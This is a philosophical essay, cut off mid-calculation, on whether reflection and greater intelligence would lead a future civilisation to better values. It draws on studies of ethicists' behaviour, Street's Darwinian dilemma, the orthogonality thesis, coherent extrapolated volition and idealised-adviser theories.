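The gap between ethicists' opinions and their conduct is the most troubling finding for the hope that a more intelligent future will reflect its way to better values. Ethicists' views on meat are very different from those of professors in other departments, and if animal suffering matters as much as many ethicists think, their views are better. Reflection may therefore have improved their moral views (the fourth step) without getting them to act on those views (the fifth). Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, treat their results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral life.

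Schwitzgebel has since suggested that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, rather than good by some absolute standard. An ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong, for example, may keep eating it because decent colleagues do. If he is right, individual reflection will change little, but reflection that shifts a whole community's habits could change a great deal, because everyone would then have a different standard to match.

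### Philosophers' judgements about cases

Perhaps philosophers judge more reliably, regardless of how they act. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with familiar puzzles. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a switch that diverts it towards one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who see the pushing case first tend to judge pulling the switch more harshly than people who see the switch case first. The order of the cases has no bearing on whether either act is right, so on this measure a better judge is one whose answers don't depend on it.

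In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of scenarios influenced professional philosophers' judgments as much as those of other academics. In a standard test of wording, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. More people choose the certain outcome when it is described as saving 200 people than when it is described as letting 400 die, although the outcome is the same.

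The researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had held stable opinions beforehand.

Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgements about cases, and these judgements qualify, since trained people made them with time to think. If their content depends partly on which case came first, two careful inquirers could start from different judgements for no good reason. A longer process of reflection might remove the difference, because it would return to the same cases many times in many orders. We can't learn whether it would from a few minutes of extra thought. But the philosophers who reported stable opinions had presumably thought about such cases before,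 and the order still affected their judgements.

### Teaching the ethics of meat

Professors choose their own subjects, so comparing ethicists with other professors can't show what effect moral argument has. Schwitzgebel, Bradley Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) by running an experiment with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. One group read an article defending vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video on the subject. The other did similar work on charitable giving.

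Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for nearly 500 students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

In a follow-up with 730 students, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer again found that students bought less meat after studying the argument. It is less clear whether such effects last. In an experiment by the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues, students who heard one talk about meat, health and the climate were still eating less meat three years later, but the talk appealed partly to their own interests.

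A 7-point drop after one class is impressive, and hard to reconcile with the behavior of the ethics professors, who have had hundreds of such classes. One explanation is that the professors' habits were already fixed. Another, which fits Schwitzgebel's idea about peers, is that the students discussed the argument together and could see classmates taking it seriously.

Calling it "better" to buy less meat assumes that the argument against eating meat was sound. A skilful article defending meat-eating might have led students to buy more. The experiment shows that a moral argument can change what people do, and the hope that reflection will improve our values depends on that. But the experiment wasn't designed to test whether good arguments change people more than bad ones. If they don't, more argument would change a civilisation's views more often without improving them.

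### Procedures for thinking together and alone

We could give people a procedure for reflection instead of relying on them to reflect well unaided. One example is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tried a simple form of it in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), which reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants in total.

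In the version of the trolley problem where pushing one man to his death would save five people, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six. They would then have a five in six chance of living if someone pushed the man, and a one in six chance if nobody did. After this exercise, participants were more likely to approve of pushing him in the ordinary case. Similar exercises made people more likely to choose the more effective of two charities when real money was at stake, and to favour self-driving cars that would minimise total deaths.

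Huang and colleagues took "better" to mean more impartial and better for people overall. Many philosophers dispute the second part, including Rawls, who thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would protect the worst-off rather than maximise the total benefit. The procedure is also impartial only among those whom participants imagine they might be, and in these experiments they were all human. Someone who imagined that she might be a broiler chicken would probably reach different conclusions about agriculture, but she would first have to accept that chickens should be included, which the procedure can't establish.

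The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades testing deliberative polling, a procedure for groups. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire and receives briefing papers that people on opposing sides have checked for balance. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, put questions to experts and answer the questionnaire again. The final opinions are meant to be better in the sense of more informed and considered, and Fishkin does not claim that they are correct.

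In 2019 he and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together in Texas for an event called America in One Room. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Before the event, 79% of the Republicans wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Afterwards 40% did, a very large change for one weekend on a question about how to treat outsiders.

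Discussion without these safeguards can have the opposite effect. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered small groups of people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and from the more conservative Colorado Springs. Each group came from a single city and discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, which left the two cities further apart.

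The difference between these results probably has little to do with how clever the participants were. Fishkin's voters met people who disagreed with them and read material they hadn't chosen. A future civilisation could arrange its debates either way, so greater intelligence alone would not determine whether discussion brought its members together.

### From human differences to far greater capacity

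All of these studies compare people who are quite similar. Kahan mainly compared people who answered three questions correctly on a numeracy test with people who answered seven. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared ethicists with other professors, who are also highly educated and sometimes think about right and wrong. A professor of chemistry differs far less from a professor of ethics than we do from a civilisation that has spent ten thousand years on ethical questions with much better minds.

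Small differences are a poor basis for predicting large ones. A benefit too small to appear in a sample of 200 professors might become enormous as it accumulates over centuries. It might also level off early, or depend on people living among neighbours whose approval they need. The encouraging results are no easier to extrapolate. A seven-point fall in meat purchases after one class doesn't mean ten classes would cut them by seventy points.

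The experiments are more useful as evidence against the bold hope that greater intelligence automatically leads to better values. Intelligent, trained people with time to think can still favour their own side, change their verdicts when the questions are reordered, and fail to follow their own conclusions about what to eat. Anyone who expects our descendants to avoid these failures needs to explain what will have changed.

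More ability would remove some of the causes. The British participants who saw the percentages were much less biased, and a sufficiently capable mind would in effect always see them. It is much less clear that more ability would have helped the ethicists who thought it wrong to eat meat and ate it anyway, because they had already worked out what they believed.

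## Is there a moral truth to find, and would it motivate those who found it?

To treat animals well, an ethicist needs a correct view about them and enough motivation to act on it. A far more intelligent civilisation would need both too. Whether it could get them depends partly on what morality is.

### How realism supports the hope

If moral realism is true, inquirers might come to agree about morality, much as astronomers in different countries came to agree about the planets because they were all observing the same ones. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest two ways this could happen. The arguments for the correct view might be much better than those for its rivals. Or the goodness of an experience might be part of the experience itself, so that anyone who has it becomes inclined to believe it is good. Either mechanism could work on aliens and AIs as well as on humans.

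Realists can also explain why moral philosophy has progressed so slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has speculated that human brains are badly suited to the subject, and he compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, better minds might quickly settle questions that have been open for two thousand years. But they would have to start from the moral judgements they inherited from us, and those might lead them to the wrong answers.

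### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues that realists cannot explain why our starting judgements would be any good. She starts from the idea that natural selection influenced what we value. A creature that treated an action's danger as a reason to do it would run off cliffs, and one drawn to attack its young would leave no descendants. Selection acted directly on basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and these tendencies later shaped our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill infants fathered by their rivals, and our moral philosophy would look very different. Street admits that this account is partly speculative, and her argument is conditional on something like it being true.

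A realist has to say how natural selection relates to moral truths that hold independently of all our attitudes. If there is no relation, Street argues, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and we would reach the moral truth only by luck.

Street argues that we have no neutral way to reflect on our values, because we can only test some value judgements against others, together with the non-moral facts. If natural selection distorted all our value judgements, it also distorted the ones we use to check the rest. This part of her argument matters most for the hope that reflection will lead to better values, because it challenges the idea that reflection can correct the distortion.

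Suppose one of Street's lion-like people takes up moral philosophy and notices that tired males sometimes spare a rival's infants. He finds no relevant difference between these infants and the ones they kill, so he concludes that males ought to kill all of a rival's infants. This reasoning makes his views more consistent but brings them no closer to the truth.

How much this damages reflection depends on how unreliable the starting judgements are. Suppose that 101 independent judgements bear on a yes-or-no moral question, and that we accept the answer most of them favour. If each judgement has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Consulting more judgements therefore magnifies whatever reliability, or unreliability, we started with. (Judgements with a common evolutionary origin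 are not independent, so the real effect would be weaker in both directions.)

The realist's other option is to say that selection and moral truth are related because it helped our ancestors to see what they had reason to do. Parfit suggested that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks that, as a scientific hypothesis, it is worse than her own "adaptive link" account. On her account, value judgements helped our ancestors by getting them to act in useful ways, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who felt that they should return favours benefited from cooperation, whether or not the feeling was correct. Street thinks her account is simpler, because it doesn't need any moral truths, and that it is clearer and better explains why we make these judgements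 and not others.

She concludes that we should give up realism, not morality. Suppose that what a person has reason to do depends on what they would judge in reflective equilibrium. Then evolution helped to shape those reasons instead of leading the person away from them, and the person can discover them by reflecting, though other people may have different reasons. So the dilemma mainly threatens the realist form of the hope.

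### How realists reply

Some critics dispute the biology in Street's argument. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on whether natural selection produced human morality in the way she assumes. If it didn't, her argument would be weaker, but that may not help the realist much. If our values came from culture instead, someone could ask why culture should have led us towards moral truth.

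Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail. The account is easiest to believe for realists who identify moral facts with natural ones. If goodness were something like whatever lets people meet their needs and live together, our ancestors would have had plenty of reasons to notice it. Street replies that naturalism escapes her dilemma only in versions she does not count as realist.

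Another reply accepts that selection never responded to moral truth but denies that the match between our values and that truth is a coincidence. The philosopher David Enoch assumes that survival is generally good. Evolution made us value things that helped our ancestors survive, so it made us value things that are generally good. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers a basic claim, such as that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution has pushed our values in roughly the right direction. If it is false, most of our values probably are mistaken, and the sceptical conclusion that Street finds far-fetched is correct. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had.

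That may be enough to defend realism, but anyone relying on future reflection needs to know which case we are in. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Street's opponents can't establish this without using the judgements she calls into question. This circularity may be excusable, since we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. But Enoch's reply is also limited to judgements about things like survival, pain, family and cooperation, which affected how many children our ancestors had. The questions that matter most for the long-term future include how many people should exist and whether simple digital minds count morally. Our ancestors faced nothing similar, so even a realist who accepts Enoch's reply should be less confident about these questions.

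Street's argument might also prove too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, presents the common response that if evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief. Few people want to say that what we ought to believe about the age of the Earth depends on our attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* make a related point about the biologist E. O. Wilson, who argued for a deflationary view of moral thought. Wilson used the same kind of reflection that has been part of sophisticated moral thinking for millennia, and it is hard to see why evolution would explain away other people's reasoning but not his.

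These replies don't all answer the same argument. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) shows that philosophers use "evolutionary debunking" for several different challenges to moral knowledge, so a reply to one may not answer another.

### How much philosophers disagree

Fourteen years after Street's paper, most philosophers who answered a large survey were still realists. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism in 2020, 26.1% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 11.8% gave some other answer. About 1,000 of them also answered a question about more specific theories:

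| Theory | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (moral facts are natural facts) | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism (moral facts are a separate kind of fact) | 26.6% |
| Constructivism (moral facts depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions) | 20.8% |
| Expressivism (moral judgements express attitudes) | 10.6% |
| Error theory (moral judgements are all false) | 5.3% |

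Respondents could choose more than one theory. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, but only 23% completed the survey. About four in five respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat the majority view as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

The figures are more useful as a measure of disagreement. Someone who gave realism a 60% probability, in line with the respondents, would still have to give a large probability to there being no independent moral truth for our descendants to discover. The disagreement may not end soon, since support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points among people who answered both this survey and one in 2009.

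### Whether a superintelligence would care

Tomasik has two objections to the claim that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and therefore do the right thing. One is based on Occam's razor. We shouldn't believe in more things than we need to explain what we observe, and he thinks we don't need a moral truth to do that. Street's argument for preferring the adaptive link account to the tracking account is a more detailed version of this objection. Realists can answer it in different ways. Huemer thinks moral truth helps to explain the spread of liberal values. Most non-naturalists think moral facts don't cause anything, so they wouldn't expect the best causal explanation of events to include them.

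Tomasik's other objection applies even if there is a moral truth. Many brilliant people know that farming makes animals suffer, but they eat meat because the harm does not move them enough. A superintelligence might react to suffering in the same way, or have no empathy at all. Meat-eating is a slightly imperfect example of people ignoring a moral truth, because many meat-eaters don't think they are doing wrong. In the 2020 survey, 48% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that eating animals and animal products is permissible. The ethicists whom Schwitzgebel and Rust studied are a better example, since some of them condemned eating meat and still ate it.

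The opposite view goes back to Plato, at least as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him. Anyone who truly knew the Good would pursue it, whatever else they wanted, so Plato would trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate people in this way, and that nothing does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) reports that contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires would override every other motive. This counts against the claim about superintelligence, which requires moral knowledge to override even very strong motives.

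### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements always motivate people to some degree. Internalists think that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least slightly moved to do it. Externalists think this is possible, because moral judgements move people only in combination with something else, such as a desire to be moral, though most people may well have that desire.

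The main argument for internalism is that motivation reliably follows changes in moral judgement. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic, until Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting. An internalist can say that this is part of what it is to change one's moral judgement. An externalist has to find a desire that would make Jones's motivation change whenever her judgement did.

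Externalists point to people who seem to make moral judgements but feel no motivation to act on them. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and people with depression as the usual examples. Internalists reply that depression can block a motive that would normally be there, and that a psychopath who calls murder "wrong" may only be reporting what other people call wrong. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 41.0% favoured internalism and 39.3% externalism.

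The dispute over internalism matters less to the hope that reflection will lead to better values than it might seem. Suppose internalism is true, and a machine knows every morally relevant fact and can predict exactly what a perfect moral judge would say, but is not moved at all. The internalist will say that the machine has not made a moral judgement. That conclusion affects how we describe the machine but doesn't make it any safer. Internalists also allow that competing desires can defeat moral motivation, so even a machine that made sincere moral judgements might not act on them.

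### Can intelligence and goals vary independently?

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", a general version of Tomasik's second point, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A system could be extremely good at all three and have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis fits well with the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never move anyone without a desire, but it doesn't depend on that theory. Even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts had to care about them, a mind might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

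Lu (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposing that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could work out moral principles, intended to follow them, and could criticise and revise them. On this proposal, an AI could be superb at moral reasoning and still have no intention of doing right.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who fear superintelligence use two ideas of intelligence at once. If intelligence is only skill at achieving given ends, it is compatible with any goal, but it may not be general enough to let a machine outwit humanity. If it is the general intelligence that humans have, it includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth pursuing. This is a fair criticism of some arguments about AI risk, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would arrive at better values. A machine that can question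 its goals must judge them by some standard, and that standard may be the goals it already has.

A more optimistic critic is the AI safety researcher known as davidad, who used to think that minds would be drawn to a "natural attractor", a set of values suited to sophisticated minds in general. He grew less confident after 2016, when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, defeated the champion Lee Sedol with great strategic ability and nothing resembling wisdom. In a 2026 conversation with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he is hopeful again because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, take in an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He thinks this teaches them enough about what is good that further reflection would improve their understanding of it.

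This is compatible with most of what Bostrom claims. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, whereas davidad is mainly predicting which ones people will build. Davidad still thinks someone could build a cold, amoral optimiser by training it from scratch, and he still sees a 5–8% risk, which he considers unacceptable. His explanation of why minds would converge is highly speculative, since it involves coalitions of minds in different universes. Even on his account, a mind has to begin in the right region to reach the attractor, so greater intelligence is not enough.

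### If the moral truth is alien

Humans care about morality more than an arbitrary machine might, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humans might not follow the moral truth either. If realism is true, morality does not depend on what we want, so it may demand things that almost nobody wants. They think the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. Our descendants would be more likely to agree about it than if realism were false, but less likely to act on it.

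Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if there is a correct moral view, people may not act on it, whichever theory of moral judgement is true. If externalism is true, people could learn the correct view and feel no pull towards it, much as many of us accept that we should give more to charity but don't. If internalism is true, learning the correct view would change what people want, so they might prefer not to learn it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest this may be why we dislike lectures about giving to charity.

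An unknown truth is harder to avoid than a lecture, because people cannot know in advance which inquiries would lead to it. They could still avoid open-ended inquiry, or choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do. A better objection is that Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how far the moral truth is from present human preferences, which our descendants won't have. An idea that horrifies one generation can seem ordinary to people who grew up with it. However, preferences could also drift further from the truth, and realism alone gives no reason to expect them to drift closer.

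Their argument also causes trouble for realists who use Enoch's answer to Street, which is that we can trust our moral judgements because evolution happened to push us towards things that really are good. The more alien the moral truth is, the less plausible that answer becomes. An alien truth would be hard to find and hard to care about once found, while one close to our evolved sympathies would be fairly easy to find and follow.

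### Wanting whatever is good

People would follow an alien moral truth if they cared about the good *de dicto*, which means wanting whatever is in fact good because it is good. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would switch on learning that something else was better, she is motivated at least partly by the good de dicto. If she would carry on regardless, she cares about the poor but not about the good as such.

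Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with a birthday gift. You want to buy your partner a present, but you strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special importance. Most people would surely buy the present anyway.

The philosopher Michael Smith thinks good people care directly about justice, equality and those they love, and that caring only about doing the right thing, whatever it may be, is a "fetish or moral vice". He uses this against externalists, who hold that moral judgements don't motivate by themselves. He thinks they must explain why a good person's behaviour changes with her moral judgement by saying that she desires to do the right thing, whatever it may be. David Copp and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir reply that a good person can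 have both motives. Someone who wants to be moral can also love her friends for their own sake, and a concern that began as a wish to do right can become independent of that wish.

The hope that reflection will improve our values needs something like the second motive. Reflection is most valuable where our direct concerns are mistaken, but a person who has only those concerns has no reason to follow its conclusions there. The students who bought less meat after an ethics class did respond to an argument, but it could appeal to a concern for animals that many of them already had. People are much less likely to give up something they love because a wiser version of themselves would.

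Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, without survey evidence, that most people today would reject the idea of reflecting on the good de dicto (whatever is in fact good) as confusing, expect their own views to survive such reflection, or find their idealised selves undesirably alien. They add that a wiser self might be unable to persuade us even if it had the chance. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of study might not convince her in an afternoon, just as a modern visitor would struggle to convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

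### Would abundance make people altruistic?

Perhaps even a weak wish to do good could determine how most of the future's wealth is spent. Advanced technology could make the people who control the future millions or even billions of times richer than we are. A tenth house adds much less to someone's life than the first, whereas saving a thousand people remains about ten times as good as saving a hundred. So as people get richer, we should expect them to satisfy their selfish wants first and then spend nearly everything else on others.

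A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that someone with a fortune of *W* million dollars spends *c* million on herself and gives the rest away, and that her satisfaction is

ln *c* + *k*(*W* − *c*)

where *k* measures how much she cares about others. An extra million spent on herself adds about 1/*c*, which shrinks as *c* grows, while an extra million given away always adds *k*. She therefore spends on herself until 1/*c* = *k* and gives away everything beyond that. If *k* = 0.1, she keeps $10 million. With a fortune of $10 million she gives nothing, and with $10 billion she gives away 99.9%.

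Actual billionaires do not behave like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which would yield about $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or roughly 6% of that income. The comparison is rough, because some billionaires intend to give most of their money away later, and Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as only weak evidence. But they also report very little correlation between people's wealth and the proportion of it they give.

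The model also assumes that every selfish want has diminishing returns, but some may not. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more blissful copies of herself. She might collect galaxies, or want larger works of art than her rival has, and then no amount will satisfy them both. If we add to the model a selfish want worth a constant *s* per million dollars, the result depends entirely on whether *s* is larger than *k*. If it is, she gives nothing away however rich she becomes. As people get richer, most of their resources therefore go to whichever want diminishes most slowly, which may not be an altruistic one.

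Altruistic spending can also fail to do good. Someone could sincerely devote a galaxy to a mistaken religion or ideology. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that abundance will probably increase the share of resources people spend altruistically, but they don't think this shows that most spending will be altruistic or that it will serve the right values.

Altruists' share of the world's wealth might also grow over time, because people who care about future generations have more reason to save. If altruists began with 1% of all wealth and theirs grew at 5% a year while everyone else's grew at 3%, they would own half of it after about 240 years. But saving would work just as well for a dynasty that wants more shrines to its founder, and it would help altruists very little if people divided up the cosmos within a few decades.

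## Would different people's reflection lead to the same values?

People who sincerely want to do good with their wealth still need to agree on what is good before they can work towards the same future. Moral realists can hope that careful inquirers would come to agree by discovering the same moral truth. Anti-realists who measure progress by idealised values can't rely on that, so they have to say how values should be idealised and whether different people would end up with the same values.

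### Ideal advisers

In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her who reasoned without mistakes would want her to want. His example is a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him feel worse and clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

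Michael Smith applies a similar idea to reasons for action. He holds that you have reason to do whatever a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual circumstances. This version has every relevant true belief and no false ones, and has made her desires coherent. She is an adviser, so what she wants you to do may differ from what she would do herself. Suppose a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that he would hit the winner if he went over to shake hands. A calm version of him would shake hands, but would advise the angry one to leave the court.

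In both theories, a single hypothetical person reflects until she has nothing relevant left to learn and no errors left to correct. Railton allows that different people's advisers may want different things for them. Smith thinks that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, we have no moral reasons of the kind we believe in. His evidence is that moral argument has often produced agreement, but this evidence is weak if much of that agreement came from trade, conquest and pressure to conform.

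The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that one adviser could say which life would be best for you. She would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside and then compare them. But what some lives are like depends partly on what the people living them don't know. A woman in a strict Amish community who has never seriously considered leaving experiences her faith differently from someone who also remembers being a stockbroker. The adviser can't have the first woman's innocence and the stockbroker's memories at the same time. Sobel considers letting the adviser live the lives one by one, forgetting each before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But it is hard to say how anyone would react to that, or why we should trust her preferences afterwards. She might wish you were dead, because your ordinary life would look to her the way life after severe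 brain damage would look to you.

Rosati adds that appreciating a life takes a certain character as well as information. An adviser who could fully appreciate both a monk's life and a gambler's would need the temperament suited to each, so it is unclear whose point of view she would be judging from.

A defender could require less of the adviser. Lonnie's adviser needs to know only a little medicine, because Lonnie already wants to feel better and is wrong about how to do it. This answer works less well when we are unsure what the goal should be, as with the question of how many people should exist.

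### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealising humanity as a whole. He wanted a goal for a future superintelligence and didn't trust its programmers, including himself, to write down the right moral principles.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A and his *volition* is for B. The superintelligence would work out humanity's volition in the same way, by modelling what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition means also modelling how people would influence one another.

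Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- Muddle is how far they contradict one another.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. At a long distance she would find them incomprehensible.

The superintelligence would act where many people's wishes agreed and were reasonably clear. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that may be a reason to stop people from destroying today's cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. (Yudkowsky was already revising these rules before he finished the paper.)

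The process has no fixed endpoint, because the superintelligence would begin by working out what procedure humanity would prefer to this one, and might then replace the whole scheme or shut itself down. Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable starting procedures might settle into different stable answers, each best by its own standard, and this didn't trouble him as long as the result was a nice place to live. He accepted that something as small as a bird singing outside the programmers' window might change humanity's fate.

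Extrapolation may also create wishes that nobody had before. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online critique, compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid switch on and off. The scientist wonders whether a huge random board could end up with every cell off. Education might turn the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, but it is hard to believe that he wanted to know the answer all along.

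### Wide reflective equilibrium

In Rawls's method, an ordinary person does the reflecting, without a superhuman adviser. She reaches equilibrium when nothing she knows of gives her reason to revise her views further, though a new argument could start the process again. Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same equilibrium.

Two people could follow the same method of reflection without error and still reach different values, because the method doesn't specify how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories on the grounds that such theories have often turned out to be true. If there is no independent moral truth, people can't defend simplicity that way in ethics, and a person who prefers simplicity and one who prefers to keep her intuitions are just reflecting differently.

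### Which idealised self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he has come to doubt that this gives her an authoritative standard. He imagines a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants a universe of tiny mirrored machines with light bouncing between them, and it thinks that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It can't explain the appeal of the machines to the ordinary Carlsmith.

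The being may have seen something wonderful, or its reflection may have gone wrong. We can't tell which by checking whether it has kept Joe's real values. On this view, his real values are whatever the right idealisation produces, so we would first need to know which idealisation is right.

Full information may not be enough to single out the right course of reflection. It would correct instrumental mistakes, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin. But Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks today's facts can't tell us what to want for its own sake should expect the same of tomorrow's facts. A fully informed person would still have to settle conflicts between her desires, and she might settle them differently depending on the order in which she learned things.

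Alternatively, each person could choose her own procedure for reflection. But many people have no settled view about how to reflect, and letting them choose would put their present opinions about it beyond criticism. Someone might choose a procedure that protects her current beliefs from further evidence. We want to say that she wouldn't choose it if she were wiser, but then we need to know which wiser version of her to ask. Asking whether a wiser version approves of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because a brainwashed person may also approve of the brainwashing.

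Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of you should think for a thousand years, it is hard to say why a hundred copies shouldn't think for a billion. Even people who agree that we should idealise people's attitudes disagree about how to do it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey, for example, argues that subjectivists should idealise attitudes, but not in the way most of them do.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are better treated as advisers whom we can choose to trust. In his view, a person has to decide at some point what to care about, and the decision partly creates her values. Yudkowsky similarly thought it unlikely in 2004 that there was a grand unifying moral theory for us to discover, and expected that people would have to decide for themselves.

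Carlsmith's possible idealised selves could still agree on some things. He doubts that many of the plausible ones would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about the galaxy-sized being's machines. Reflection may be better at ruling out terrible futures than at choosing the best one.

### Reflection and drift

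Values also change through fashion, illness, advertising and boredom. When they change for no reason that the person could give or would accept, it seems more accurate to call the change drift than reflection. The difference is clear in extreme cases, such as a blow to the head, but not always. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may consider it brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes.

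One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could convince you of anything isn't giving you good reasons. But children grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few people think this discredits their love of home. And the novel passes the test, because it works only because of its content.

Another test is whether the same person would reach the same values if she started again and met the same books and arguments in a different order. If her conclusions depend on the order, or on something as irrelevant as the weather, much of the change was drift, however thoughtful each step seemed to her. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, philosophers gave different verdicts when they saw the same cases in a different order, so training doesn't remove this kind of noise. The egoist novel might pass this test too, because a process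 can be perfectly repeatable and still lead people to bad values.

### Free parameters

In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even people who accept the same moral theory may want very different futures. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. To want the same future, they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which brains or other physical structures produce the most happiness with the resources available. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions "free parameters". If no moral truth settles them, it is hard to see why people with different intuitions would all give the same answers.

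A small difference in one parameter can matter a great deal. Suppose that Ann and Ben both want to maximise pleasure, and that both think the pleasure a digital mind can feel depends on the amount of hardware, *s*, that runs it. Ann values the pleasure of such a mind at *s*^1.1 and Ben values it at *s*^0.9. With a fixed stock of hardware *R*, they can run *R*/*s* minds, so the total is

*R* × *s*^0.1 for Ann, and *R* × *s*^−0.1 for Ben.

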